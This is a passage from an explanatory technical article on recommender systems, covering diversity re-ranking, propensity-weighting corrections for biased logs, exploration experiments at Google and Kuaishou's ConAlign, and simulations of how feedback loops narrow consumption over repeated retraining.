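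They also ran a four-week live test on a film service, with 5% of users in each group and eight films per list. Compared with ranking by relevance alone, MMR raised viewing time by 0.86% and the DPP raised it by 1.52%. Variety increased engagement here, but they reported only titles and minutes watched, so we can't tell whether people watched a broader mix. YouTube has also tested a DPP on live users.

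The method can go wrong if similarity scores are negative. Two items with a similarity of −1 are as different as possible, yet 1 − S² is 0, the same as for duplicates. Chen, Zhang and Zhou avoid this by rescaling similarities to run from 0 to 1. The method also limits the length of the list. If 64 numbers describe each item, any set of more than 64 items has a volume of zero, so the determinant is the same for good and bad lists.

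### Sliding windows for endless feeds

Someone scrolling through a feed may see hundreds of items but only a few at a time, so a sliding window compares each candidate with only the last few items. A window of w items reduces the computation for a DPP to the order of wNM, which is a tenth of the original for a list of 100 and a window of ten. But with that window, the eleventh item can be a near-copy of the first, and a feed can repeat the same cycle of topics indefinitely.

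Huang and colleagues argue that people remember what they have scrolled past. Their method, sliding spectrum decomposition, defines diversity over all the overlapping windows in a feed. In its simplest practical form, it picks the post with the highest value of

rᵢ + γ ‖vᵢ⊥‖

where vᵢ⊥ is what remains of the post's vector after the system subtracts the parts that overlap with recent posts. If all vectors start with a length of 1, the second thriller keeps √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 of its length and the comedy keeps 0.99, so the comedy comes second if γ is above about 0.27. The stored vectors of recent posts have already lost their overlap with earlier ones. Posts that have left the window therefore still influence the choice.

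Xiaohongshu picks 80 posts from 600 candidates and describes each with 65 numbers. Ignoring constant factors, the selection takes about 3 million operations with this method and about 55 million with a DPP that has a window of ten. In practice, this method cut the delay on the slowest 1% of requests by 7 milliseconds.

In a seven-day test with 10% of users in each group, the simplified method raised time spent by 0.42% and engagement by 0.81% relative to a DPP. It also raised the number of categories each person clicked on by 0.68%. Few of these tests report such a measure of consumption, but people who click more usually reach more categories anyway, so this gain may not reflect broader interests.

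All these algorithms also depend on their similarity scores, which are least reliable for obscure items. Huang and colleagues took posts with fewer than three engagements in a month and found the ten nearest neighbours of each. When they computed similarity from users' behaviour, only 44% of the neighbours of sports posts were about sport. A model that used text and images raised this to 75%. An algorithm that relies on the behavioural scores could therefore rate a feed full of sport as varied.

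### Choosing the stage of the pipeline

Re-ranking can only select from the candidates that retrieval returns. If a viewer's history is 30% action but only one action film survives retrieval, no setting of λ can put three on a ten-item list. According to the survey *Calibrated Recommendations*, most calibration studies re-rank the top 100 items. A larger pool allows more variety but takes longer to process and includes items that are less relevant.

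Li and colleagues compared several stages in live tests on their short-video platform, with more than ten million users in total. The first of their three methods explored categories that a user had seldom seen. At retrieval, it guaranteed some videos from these categories high places in the initial, rough ranking, presumably because the ranking model would otherwise have removed them.

The second method divided each video's predicted score by the average engagement rate of its category. A film clip that scores 0.40 in a category averaging 0.40 gets 1.0, while a religious video that scores 0.25 in a category averaging 0.20 gets 1.25 and ranks above it. The third method used sliding spectrum decomposition with a window of ten. The table shows the changes relative to the existing system.

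| Method | Stage | Repetition among neighbouring videos | Categories shown over a longer period | Long views | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Retrieval | −1.09% | +1.27% | +0.02% | −0.01% |
| Exploration | Final ranking | −1.61% | +0.77% | +0.06% | 0.00% |
| Category adjustment | Rough ranking | −0.86% | +2.76% | +0.08% | +0.12% |
| Category adjustment | Final ranking | −3.34% | +3.36% | +0.18% | +0.17% |
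| Sliding windows | Final ranking | −4.65% | −0.18% | +0.92% | +0.08% |
| Sliding windows | Re-ranking | −2.31% | −0.06% | −0.22% | +0.10% |

Sliding windows reduced repetition the most. People saw about half a percent more categories within a single session, so the feed would have felt more varied, but they did not see more categories over the longer period. The method seems to have spread out the interests that the ranking model already favoured.

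Adjusting scores by category widened the range of categories people saw and, to a lesser extent, the range they watched. The number of broad categories in which people watched or engaged with videos rose by 0.41% with the adjustment in the final ranking and by 0.10% with it in the rough ranking. Wider exposure matters for the feedback loop because the next model can learn about a category only if people have seen it.

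Li and colleagues conclude that the final ranking is the best place to act, because earlier stages contain too many videos that the user won't like, and by the re-ranking stage most of the remaining videos match the user's main interests. The evidence is good for category adjustment, which did better in the final ranking on every measure in the table. It is weaker for exploration, because the two stages used different algorithms and the retrieval version introduced more new categories. The tests also lasted only 3 to 13 days, so users had little time to develop an interest in unfamiliar categories.

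### Diversity in the training loss

Designers can also build variety into the model itself. Training normally minimises a loss, which measures prediction error, and a diversity term changes the goal to

minimise error − μ D

where D is a measure of diversity and μ is its weight. Li and colleagues cite work by Wasilewski and Hurley, who used the average distance between items as D in a matrix factorisation model. This approach avoids the cost of re-ranking every list. But many models learn from one item or one pair at a time, while diversity and calibration are properties of a whole list, which is why Steck chose to re-rank.

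*Sequential Recommendation with Controllable Diversification* (2023) works on the item vectors instead. During training, these can crowd into a few directions, giving different items similar vectors. The paper measures this by dividing the vectors' strength in each independent direction by the largest strength and adding up the results. Strengths of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.3, while four equal strengths give 4. A term in the loss favours higher totals. Spreading the vectors out makes varied lists easier to produce but doesn't guarantee them, and changing the term's weight means retraining the model.

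### Generative recommenders

Generative recommenders, a newer kind of system, do not have separate retrieval and ranking stages. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) explains that they generate the next item's code one token at a time, much as a language model generates text. These codes are called semantic IDs, and related items are supposed to share their first tokens. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta have also used semantic IDs as inputs to conventional ranking models.

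Generation can drop candidates too. These systems usually save time with beam search, which keeps only the few most probable partial codes at each step. Suppose the first token stands for a genre, and the model gives drama a probability of 0.5, comedy 0.3 and documentary 0.2. A beam of two drops every documentary at the first step. If one documentary had a probability of 0.18 and no drama or comedy had more than 0.05, the search would lose the most likely item in the catalogue.

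Wang and Li (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, measured losses of this kind in TIGER, a widely studied generative recommender. They looked at items that users had chosen next and that were plausible recommendations before the codes narrowed the candidates. Only 29.9% of these were still available after the last semantic token. As with retrieval, re-ranking can't bring back the rest.

Reserving part of the beam for codes with different first tokens would make the list more varied only if shared tokens reliably indicated similar items. Across eight ways of building the codes and three sets of Amazon products, Wang and Li found that items with neighbouring codes included only 32.2% of an item's ten nearest neighbours in the original vectors. Codes that look different may therefore belong to very similar products.

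There is little direct evidence on how varied the resulting lists are. *From Token Generation to Item Ranking* (2026) compares its own method, DiGR, with two other generative recommenders on musical instruments. The entropy of categories in the top 20 was 1.96 for DiGR, 1.86 for RPG and 1.82 for LC-Rec, equivalent to about 7.1, 6.4 and 6.2 equally common categories. DiGR was also more accurate, so its lists were more varied without being less relevant. But all three systems are generative, so the comparison does not show whether their lists are more or less varied than those of a conventional pipeline with a re-ranking step.

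## Correcting the data the next model learns from

A varied list changes what people see, but the next model still learns only from items that the system showed. Suppose a video service reserves one place in ten for a documentary and fills it with the one that scores highest for each viewer. The log now contains reactions to documentaries, so the next model can learn who likes them. But nearly all of these reactions are to the few documentaries that the old model already scored highly. A documentary that it scored too low still gets no views, so the log contains no reactions that could raise its score.

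Variety therefore weakens the loop only if it brings in feedback on items the system would otherwise have left out. In live tests by Li and colleagues, adjusting scores by category brought in such feedback, but sliding windows did not. Even this wider feedback is subject to position bias if the documentary always appears last in the list. Engineers can account for the system's selection by reweighting their existing data, or they can collect some data that the system did not select.

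### Weighting by the chance of being shown

Suppose a service has 100 users. Fifty are fans of a certain kind of item and like it with probability 0.8, and the other 50 like it with probability 0.2. The system can roughly identify the fans, so it shows the item to 90% of them (45 people) and to 10% of the others (five people). On average, 36 of the fans and one of the others like it, which gives a raw like rate of 37 out of 50, or 74%. If everybody had seen the item, an average of 50 out of 100 would have liked it.

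A bigger log wouldn't help, because the raw rate would still be 74% with a million users. Similarly, Chen and colleagues write in their survey that a model trained on a skewed log can fit it perfectly and still be some way from the best model, however long the log is.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects the estimate by making each response stand for the people who had the same chance of seeing the item but didn't see it. The propensity is the probability that the system showed a given item to a given user. The estimate is

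(1/N) Σ yᵤ / pᵤ

where N is the number of all users, the sum runs over those who saw the item, yᵤ is 1 if user u liked it and 0 otherwise, and pᵤ is that user's propensity. In the example, the fans' 36 likes become 36 / 0.9 = 40, and the single like from the others becomes 1 / 0.1 = 10. Together they make 50 out of 100, the true rate.

This works in general because a user with propensity pᵤ enters the sum with probability pᵤ and contributes yᵤ / pᵤ, so the average contribution is pᵤ × yᵤ / pᵤ = yᵤ, the same as if the system had shown the item to everyone. Dividing each item's clicks by its views, as in the two-item shop, is the simplest version of this correction. It is enough there because all shoppers are alike.

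*Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) brought the method to recommender systems from causal inference, where a similar problem arises when doctors give a drug mainly to the patients they expect to benefit. To train a model instead of estimating a like rate, engineers replace yᵤ with the model's prediction error (*Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias*, 2024). They then multiply each error about a fan by 1.1 and each error about one of the others by ten.

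Large weights make the estimate unstable. Only five non-fans see the item, and each like from them counts for ten people. If two of the five happen to like it, the estimate rises to 60%, and if none do, it falls to 40%. A common remedy is to cap the weights. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) describes this as putting a lower bound on the propensities. With a cap of 5, the like from the non-fans counts for five people, and the estimate averages 45%.

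Capping makes the estimate wrong on average but less variable. If the system decides independently whether to show the item to each user, capping reduces the standard deviation from 10.5 percentage points to 6.1. When the five points of bias are included, the typical error (the root mean square) is 7.9 points with the cap and 10.5 without it, so the cap helps. With 10,000 users, the typical error would be 5.0 points with the cap and 1.1 without it. A cap that improves the estimate for an obscure item with few views can therefore make it worse for a popular one.

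### When the propensities are wrong

The method requires each user's chance of seeing the item. Suppose engineers can't tell fans from others and use the overall figure of 50 viewers out of 100 users. Every like then counts twice, and the estimate is 2 × 37 / 100 = 74%, the same as without weighting.

*PUID* (2026) discusses this as hidden confounding, where an unrecorded factor affects both what people see and how they respond. The estimated propensities then differ from the true ones. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes one response, which is to assume that the estimated propensities are off by no more than a set amount and train the model for the worst case within that range. This protects against moderate errors, but it requires guessing how large the errors could be.

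Doubly robust estimation adds a second safeguard. It starts with a model's guess ŷᵤ for every user and uses the weighted responses only to correct the guesses:

(1/N) [Σ ŷᵤ + Σ (yᵤ − ŷᵤ) / pᵤ]

The first sum runs over all users and the second over those who saw the item. Suppose the model predicts 0.74 for every user, so the first sum is 74. The 45 fans who saw the item gave 36 likes against a predicted 33.3, which adds 2.7 / 0.9 = 3. The five others gave one like against a predicted 3.7, which subtracts 2.7 / 0.1 = 27. The result is 74 + 3 − 27 = 50, which is correct despite the model's poor predictions because the propensities are accurate.

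Good guesses can also make up for bad propensities. If the model correctly guesses 0.8 for fans and 0.2 for the others, the first sum is already 50 and the corrections average zero whatever the propensities are. But if both are wrong, with a guess of 0.74 and a propensity of 0.5 for everybody, the answer is 74% again. A service that has no record of who the fans are could easily get both wrong.

These weights cannot replace missing observations. If the system never showed the item to non-fans, the weighted estimate would settle at 40%, because the non-fans' ten likes would never appear. A re-ranker that always returns the same list for the same person creates this problem for every item it leaves out, since each item's propensity is either 0 or 1.

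### Exploration and what it costs

Exploration means showing items partly to learn about them. A system can do this by drawing some recommendations at random in proportion to their scores. Every candidate then has a known chance of appearing, which makes weighting possible. The purest form is random traffic, a small share of recommendations that the system chooses uniformly at random. In random traffic, every user in the example would be equally likely to see the item, and the like rate among those who saw it would be 50% on average, without any weights.

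Collecting this information means showing users some videos they are less likely to enjoy. If people like 10% of the videos a service recommends but only 2% of random ones, making one video in a hundred random reduces likes by 0.8%. That is a large loss for a mature service, where improvements in live tests are often a tenth of a percent or less. Ten million random views would also give a catalogue of ten million videos only one view each on average, which is too few to judge any single video, although it may be enough to learn what kinds of video people respond to.

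More selective exploration, such as Spotify's method for new podcasts, gives users fewer poor recommendations because it favours items that might turn out well. Some users will still tire of it sooner than others. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines exploration saturation as the point at which more exploration stops making recommendations more useful to a person and may start to reduce engagement. Since that point differs between users, a single rate of exploration can leave some of them worse off.

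### Google's experiments with exploration

Exploration can also benefit the person who sees the unfamiliar item. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, on a Google platform with billions of users. Their recommender chose hundreds of candidates from the ten million most popular items, and a separate ranking system then decided what to show. The recommender learned from logs, using a correction closely related to inverse propensity weighting. It multiplied each logged outcome by π/β, where β is the probability that the old system would choose the item and π is the probability that the new one would. If the old system was half as likely as the new one to choose an item, the outcome for that item counted double.

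The researchers compared two ways of making this recommender explore. The first added an entropy bonus, which rewarded the system for spreading its choices more evenly over the catalogue. The second multiplied the reward by four when a user enjoyed an item from a topic they had not engaged with in the past seven days. As with Pinterest's later reward for new interests, unfamiliar items that the user ignored received no reward.

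The table shows the results on held-out logs and the effect on Google's main measure of user enjoyment in live tests. Serendipity here is the average share of recommended items that the user enjoyed and whose topic was new to them.

| Method | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Serendipity | Enjoyment in the live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing recommender | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | Baseline |
| Small entropy bonus | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 | No significant gain |
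| Larger entropy bonus | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | Slightly worse |
| Reward for new interests | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Significant gain |

The larger entropy bonus produced as much diversity as the reward for new interests, and the smaller one was about as accurate, but neither made users enjoy the platform more. The reward for new interests did, and it differed from both bonuses in its greater serendipity. This is good evidence that variety alone does little for users and that finding something new they like does more. But rewarding unfamiliar creators instead of unfamiliar topics had no effect on enjoyment, so the kind of novelty matters too.

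In a six-week live test of the reward, users in the test group engaged with more topics each week than those in the control group. The gap grew over time, which suggests that some of the new interests lasted. In another experiment, the team marked these new interests in the user's history so that the model could respond to them more strongly. Users came back on more days, and more of the casual users (those active on one to four days in a fortnight) became core users.

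Exploration can also benefit users who took no part in it, because once the system finds an audience for an obscure video, it can recommend that video to everyone. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Value of Exploration*, note that ordinary live tests of exploration often show no change in engagement or even a loss, because they miss these later benefits. The team therefore gave each test group its own share of the videos as well as its own users, so that discoveries in one group could not help the other. Exploration increased the number of videos that went on to attract a set number of positive responses.

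A larger pool of proven videos is useful only if viewers benefit from it. To test this, the researchers withheld part of the catalogue from some users and found a link between the size of the pool and long-term user experience. The case for exploration combines this link with the finding that exploration enlarges the pool, so it assumes that the videos exploration adds are about as valuable to viewers as the ones the researchers withheld.

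The same work tested a neural linear bandit, which fits a linear model to the last layer of a neural network. The linear model produces an estimate for each item and measures how uncertain that estimate is, so the system can show uncertain items more often. This disrupts recommendations much less than random traffic does. However, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, point out that Google's bandits learned from moves between interests already in the logs, so they too were subject to the feedback loop.

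Google next looked for ideas outside the logs. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) describes a system in which the language model Gemini receives two topics from a user's history and predicts a new one. An ordinary recommender then selects videos within that topic. The engineers trained Gemini on fewer than 8,000 examples of successful moves between interests, because it tended to repeat its training data and a larger set might have led it to copy the existing recommender's patterns.

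Gemini's suggestions were not always relevant. Training it directly on user feedback made it repeat the same popular topics, such as cats, toys and the pop group BTS, and after 5,000 training steps only 2% of its answers were in the right format. In the 2025 work, Wang, Liu and colleagues instead had Gemini produce five times as many suggestions as they needed and trained a second model to pick the ones that similar users had responded to. In live tests, people watched more of what the system recommended and engaged with more interests. The share of videos from unfamiliar topics was slightly lower than with Gemini alone but higher than with any other method in use.

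The ranking stage can still filter out what exploration finds. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a small version of Gemini describe each user's existing interests and propose related new ones. Over more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04%, active users by 0.03% and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04%. Videos retrieved through the new interests got 40.9% fewer views than those retrieved through existing ones, but people who saw them were 13.6% more likely to watch them.

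One would expect this pattern if the ranker underrates unfamiliar videos, so that only the best get through. The averages don't prove this, because the new interests might have produced a few excellent videos and many poor ones. But if the ranker learns from skewed logs, exploration at retrieval will have a limited effect until engineers correct the ranker as well.

### ConAlign: learning from permanent random traffic

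The Chinese short-video service Kuaishou has applied a correction of this kind to its ranking model. Few studies have tested such corrections in live use. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy in live use or in simulations with repeated retraining.

*ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou collects its random data. Each time the system builds a feed, it has a small fixed probability of adding one random video. It draws the video uniformly from the full pool of candidates and inserts it at a random position, bypassing all the ranking models. Randomizing the position stops the layout of the feed from distorting users' responses. Kuaishou had previously run random insertion for two weeks to create the public dataset KuaiRand, but this version runs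 permanently, so the data keep up with new videos and changing tastes.

The random stream is tiny compared with the ordinary log, and a model trained on it alone would learn very little. ConAlign therefore uses two connected neural networks, called towers. The biased tower learns from the ordinary log, using both general information, such as a video's category and a user's profile, and detailed records of how particular users and items have interacted. The unbiased tower learns from the random stream. It receives the general information and the biased tower's last internal layer, which summarises what that tower has learned, but not the detailed records. Only the unbiased tower's score counts in the final ranking.

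This arrangement could still make the unbiased tower forget useful patterns from the ordinary log. An extra term in its training goal pulls it towards the biased tower when the biased tower does better:

minimise L_random + λ L_align

where L_random is the unbiased tower's prediction error on random data and L_align is the average difference between the two towers' last internal layers. The weight λ sets the strength of the pull. The alignment term applies only to examples on which the biased tower has the smaller prediction error, a condition that works like a gate.

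Suppose someone watches a video that the biased tower gave an 80% probability and the unbiased tower 60%. With the usual logarithmic loss, their errors are −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln 0.6 = 0.51, so the gate opens and the unbiased tower's prediction moves toward the biased tower's. If the biased tower had predicted 50%, its error would have been 0.69 and the gate would have stayed closed. Training on the random data or the alignment term does not change the biased tower.

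Zhang and colleagues first compared ConAlign with other corrections on three public datasets that include responses to randomly chosen items. Coat has ratings of coats from 290 people, Yahoo! R3 has ratings of songs, and KuaiRand has clicks and views of short videos. The table shows how often each model ranked an item the user liked above one they didn't, using only the random test data (guessing would score 0.5).

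| Method | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.665 | 0.646 | 0.562 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.674 | 0.644 | 0.542 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.684 | 0.645 | 0.466 |
| InterD | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.625 |
| ConAlign | 0.686 | 0.684 | 0.637 |

Inverse propensity weighting and doubly robust estimation helped on Coat, made almost no difference on Yahoo! R3 and hurt performance on KuaiRand, where doubly robust estimation was worse than guessing. Both methods rely on estimated propensities, so poor estimates are the most likely reason. The results show that such weights can be risky when the true propensities are unknown, though better estimates might have improved performance.

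ConAlign had an advantage because it trained on random data of the same kind as the test data, so a more informative comparison is with InterD, an earlier method that also uses random data. ConAlign was only slightly better than InterD on random test data, and InterD was slightly better on ordinary test data for Yahoo! R3 and KuaiRand. But ConAlign trained on Yahoo! R3 in about two minutes, while InterD took almost three hours, which matters for a service that trains its models continuously.

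A further experiment on Yahoo! R3 tested the parts of the design separately. The biased tower alone scored 0.646 on random data and 0.657 on ordinary data. Adding the unbiased tower without alignment raised the score on random data to 0.683 but lowered the score on ordinary data to 0.629. Adding the gated alignment term raised the score on ordinary data to 0.654 and left the score on random data almost unchanged at 0.684. Without the gate, when the towers were aligned on every example, the score on random data fell to 0.672. Nearly all of the correction therefore came from the random data, while alignment mainly prevented a loss of accuracy on the recommendations people normally see.

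Kuaishou then tested ConAlign on 10% of its user traffic. Before the test, the team ran the same system for both groups for seven days and confirmed that the groups behaved alike.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | +0.069% | +0.01% to +0.13% |
| Retention over seven days | +0.029% | +0.005% to +0.055% |
| Interest categories per user | +0.097% | +0.01% to +0.18% |
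| Category concentration within a session | −0.083% | −0.15% to −0.02% |
| Videos played to the end | +0.277% | +0.11% to +0.45% |
| Watch time | +0.075% | −0.06% to +0.20% |

People developed slightly broader interests, saw slightly less concentrated feeds and returned slightly more often, while watch time did not change significantly. An interest category counts only if a user has responded positively to enough videos in it over seven days, so the measure reflects what people watched and liked as well as what they were shown. The gain in interest categories is very small. If users averaged ten, it would amount to one extra category for about every 100 people. Part of the gain may come from people watching more videos, although that would not explain the less concentrated feeds.

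ConAlign's training objective rewards only accurate prediction, with no diversity term, yet recommendations became more varied. This is what one would expect if the old model had been underestimating users' interest in content it seldom showed. The result therefore supports correcting the data, but it is not evidence for adding a diversity weight to the objective. The evidence for using random data is also not quite complete, because the test compared the whole design with Kuaishou's existing ranker, and the additional network may have contributed to the gains.

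The test probably also leaves out any engagement lost by showing random videos. Random insertion is a permanent part of Kuaishou's service, so the control group presumably saw random videos too. In that case the table measures the benefit of using the data once the service has collected them. Zhang and colleagues say the insertions are too rare to have more than a minimal effect on short-term engagement, which is plausible, but the gains are so small that even a minor loss would matter.

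Both of ConAlign's diversity measures describe individual users. Zhang and colleagues do not report a Gini coefficient or any other catalogue-wide measure, so attention may have become more concentrated on fewer items at the same time. The same is possible with Pinterest's reward for new interests.

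## Testing whether the effect lasts when the model is retrained

Most of the evidence so far comes from fixed logs or from live tests that lasted a few weeks. But platforms retrain their recommenders for years, and a method that makes today's lists more varied may have little effect on how varied the lists are after 50 more rounds of retraining.

### Why one offline score is not enough

In an offline test, researchers hide part of a log of user interactions, train a model on the rest and check how well its recommendations match the hidden part. They can also measure how diverse those recommendations are. But no users respond to them, so the log stays the same whatever the model recommends.

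Suppose two re-rankers each cut the share of hits in a list from 80% to 60% and get the same offline score for diversity. People click on the niche items that the first re-ranker adds, so the next model learns to recommend more of them without re-ranking, which weakens the feedback loop that favours hits. The second re-ranker adds niche items that suit people badly, so people skip them and the next model ranks such items even lower, which strengthens the loop.

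A system can meet its target in every round while the underlying gap grows. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, simulated a social network that suggests new connections to its 1,000 members. The majority group made up 65% of members but got 75.5% of the exposure in these suggestions. Requiring equal exposure per person reduced that share to 66.3%, close to the target.

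Majority members had about 30% more connections than minority members at the start, and without the rule this lead doubled to 60% after 2,500 steps. With the rule, the gap still grew, but more slowly. Majority members asked for suggestions more often and were more likely to connect with the people they saw. The study is about groups of people, so its numbers don't carry over to songs or films. But niche songs could fall further behind in the same way if they get their share of exposure and listeners play them less often.

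### How to simulate retraining

Researchers study longer periods by simulating users. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Train the recommender on a starting log, which may be real or artificial.
2. Write a choice model, a rule that determines which items a simulated user picks.
3. Produce a list for each user, and re-rank it if the test includes an intervention.
4. Let the simulated users choose, and add their choices to the log.
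5. Retrain the recommender on the larger log.
6. Measure accuracy, popularity and diversity, then go back to step 3.

The researchers then repeat the simulation from the same starting log without the intervention. The effect in round t is the difference between the two runs:

Δₜ = Mₜ(with) − Mₜ(without)

where M is any of the measures. The second run is necessary because some measures change anyway as the log grows.

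A re-ranker can have a lasting effect without weakening the feedback loop. Suppose the Gini coefficient of the recommendations rises from 0.70 to 0.80 over 50 rounds without an intervention. A re-ranker that keeps it 0.05 lower throughout has a lasting effect, but the coefficient still rises by 0.10, from 0.65 to 0.75. A re-ranker that limited the rise to 0.01 would nearly stop the recommendations from narrowing.

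Another useful check is to switch off the re-ranker at the end and see what the retrained model recommends without it. If the lists immediately return to what they would have been if it had never been used, the re-ranker was masking the feedback loop. Akpinar and colleagues describe an earlier music simulation by Ferraro and others in which the recommender gradually started to make fairer recommendations on its own.

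Few remedies have been tested this way. Of the 24 studies in Stoecker and colleagues' systematic review, 14 used simulation, seven used live tests and three used both. Two of the simulations were not about recommenders. Seventeen studies changed how the model learns, and only three tested re-ranking, although services often add variety when they re-rank.

Thirteen of the 24 studies measured only performance, such as click-through rate, so they could not show whether the bias had shrunk. Six of the seven studies that used only live tests had this problem. The review also cites a survey of popularity bias research in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests and never updated the model.

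### Re-ranking over about 50 rounds

Holzleitner and colleagues ran one of the broadest simulations of re-ranking. They compared eight algorithms, two from each of four families: neighbourhood and graph methods, linear models, matrix factorisation and neural networks. The baseline was a ninth recommender that showed everyone the most popular items. In each of about 50 rounds, every user got a list of 30 items, picked one uniformly at random and rated it. The ratings averaged 4 out of 5. The algorithms then retrained before the next round.

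The researchers added two re-rankers, xQuAD and calibration, with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Calibration matched the mix of popular and less popular items in a user's history, rather than the mix of genres as in Steck's original version, so the results provide little evidence about genre variety.

The four datasets differ in how much data the system has on each user at the start. Since every user adds one choice per round, the share of the final log that comes from the simulation also differs between datasets.

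| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions per user at the start | Simulated share of the log after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 5,949 | 2,810 | 96 | 34% |
| MovieLens-100k | 887 | 822 | 59 | 46% |
| Epinions | 8,485 | 8,462 | 35 | 59% |
| Amazon Music | 10,631 | 8,594 | 10 | 84% |

Without re-ranking, every algorithm concentrated its recommendations on fewer items over time, except the neural model NeuMF on the smallest dataset. The average popularity of recommended items also rose faster than the growth of the log alone would cause. On Epinions, each round adds about one interaction per item, so random recommendations would raise the average by about one per round, but the actual increases were much larger.

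On MovieLens-1M, re-ranking kept popularity bias lower throughout the simulation. Holzleitner and colleagues single out BPR, a form of matrix factorisation, and EASE, a linear model. The effect was noticeable only at weights of 0.6 or 0.8, and xQuAD often brought in more long-tail items than calibration did. On the much sparser Epinions dataset, even these high weights often had little effect. The smaller MovieLens dataset gave results similar to MovieLens-1M, and Amazon Music gave results similar to Epinions.

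The weaker effect on sparse data has at least two possible explanations. A model with little information about obscure items may give them such low scores that re-ranking can't lift them far. The feedback loop may also be stronger, because the recommender's own past choices make up more of the log. The simulation can't separate these explanations, since the datasets differ in many other ways.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. Mult-VAE, a neural model with medium to high accuracy, recommended more of the long tail than the linear models did. Combined with xQuAD, it also came closest to being equally good at finding the popular and the unpopular items that users liked, on both MovieLens-1M and Epinions. A team could therefore reduce popularity bias by changing the model before adding a re-ranker.

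This is good evidence that the effect of re-ranking can last on dense data, given the assumptions about users. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because Holzleitner and colleagues present the results as curves and could not apply the usual statistical tests. They also discuss accuracy only for the algorithms without re-ranking, so it is unclear how much a weight of 0.8 reduces accuracy.

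### The diversity paradox

In several earlier studies, recommenders appeared to make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating everyone's attention on fewer items. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) examined it by varying the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

The simulation used purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers across 1,448 product categories, and listening records for 366 Last.fm users and 9,254 artists. Each simulated person made as many purchases or plays on a given day as they had in the real data. The simulation ran for 24 months, and the recommender retrained every month. The researchers tested eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with five runs of each combination.

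The results look different depending on whether one compares adoption rates at the end of the run or follows a single rate over time.

| Measure | Higher adoption rates, compared at the end | Change over 24 months at a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Gini coefficient | Small changes on Amazon, a sharp fall on Last.fm | Rose at every rate on both |
| Collective Gini coefficient | Mostly higher on Amazon, little change on Last.fm | Rose, but more slowly as time went on |
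| Overlap between users | More than doubled on Amazon under three recommenders, rose by at most 15% on Last.fm | Rose on Amazon, almost flat on Last.fm |

At the end of the run, people who relied more on recommendations had lower individual coefficients, especially on Last.fm, so their habits seemed more varied. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) had made only this comparison in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. On Amazon data, they found that the individual coefficient was 11% to 35% lower with full adoption than with none, and concluded that the loop increases individual diversity.

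The later work shows why that conclusion was premature. In its simulations, the adoption rate mainly affected people's starting individual coefficients, and the trend was similar at every rate. Suppose the coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.60 without recommendations and from 0.40 to 0.50 with heavy use of them. The heavy users look more varied at the end because their coefficient is lower, but both groups became less varied by the same amount.

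The concentration of collective demand is easier to attribute to the recommenders, at least on Amazon. With the SpectralCF recommender, the collective coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In a sample of products from that simulation, raising adoption from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced sales of every other product. The size of the effect depended heavily on the algorithm, and ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a person already uses, shifted some demand to niche items.

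### Narrowing without a recommender

At an adoption rate of zero, nobody takes a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused the narrowing in that run. The recommender's effect is the difference between that run and the others. Barlacchi and colleagues write that the feedback loop narrows people's consumption whatever the adoption rate, but at zero the only feedback loop is the one in their model of independent choice.

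In that model, 40% of the items a user considers are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are unfamiliar. The user then chooses among them at random, with a higher chance for items of higher utility:

V = c + G ln(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise

Here s is the item's popularity, G is the user's own Gini coefficient and λ sets a bonus for rare items. The term c is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the choice. Ignoring the noise and the rarity bonus, a user with G = 0.5 in the standard version of this rule is about 9.5 times as likely to choose an item with 1,000 past purchases as one with ten. At G = 0.6, the ratio is about 15.

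In the simulation, shoppers with more concentrated habits are drawn more strongly to popular items, which can concentrate their habits further, and the model updates both the habits and the attraction as it runs. So some of the narrowing that occurs when no one uses the recommender may come from the researchers' assumptions about shoppers.

The measure could also produce an upward trend when people's habits haven't changed. Because it measures evenness among the items a person has already consumed, it can rise even as their range broadens. Suppose someone spends half their purchases on coffee and splits the rest equally among ten other products. After ten purchases, they might have bought coffee five times and five other products once each, which gives a coefficient of 0.33. After 100 purchases, they have bought coffee 50 times and each of the ten others five times. The coefficient has risen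 to 0.41, although their habits are the same and they have gone from six products to 11. If the coefficient covers each person's whole history, as its definition suggests, some of the reported loss of diversity may come from the measure itself.

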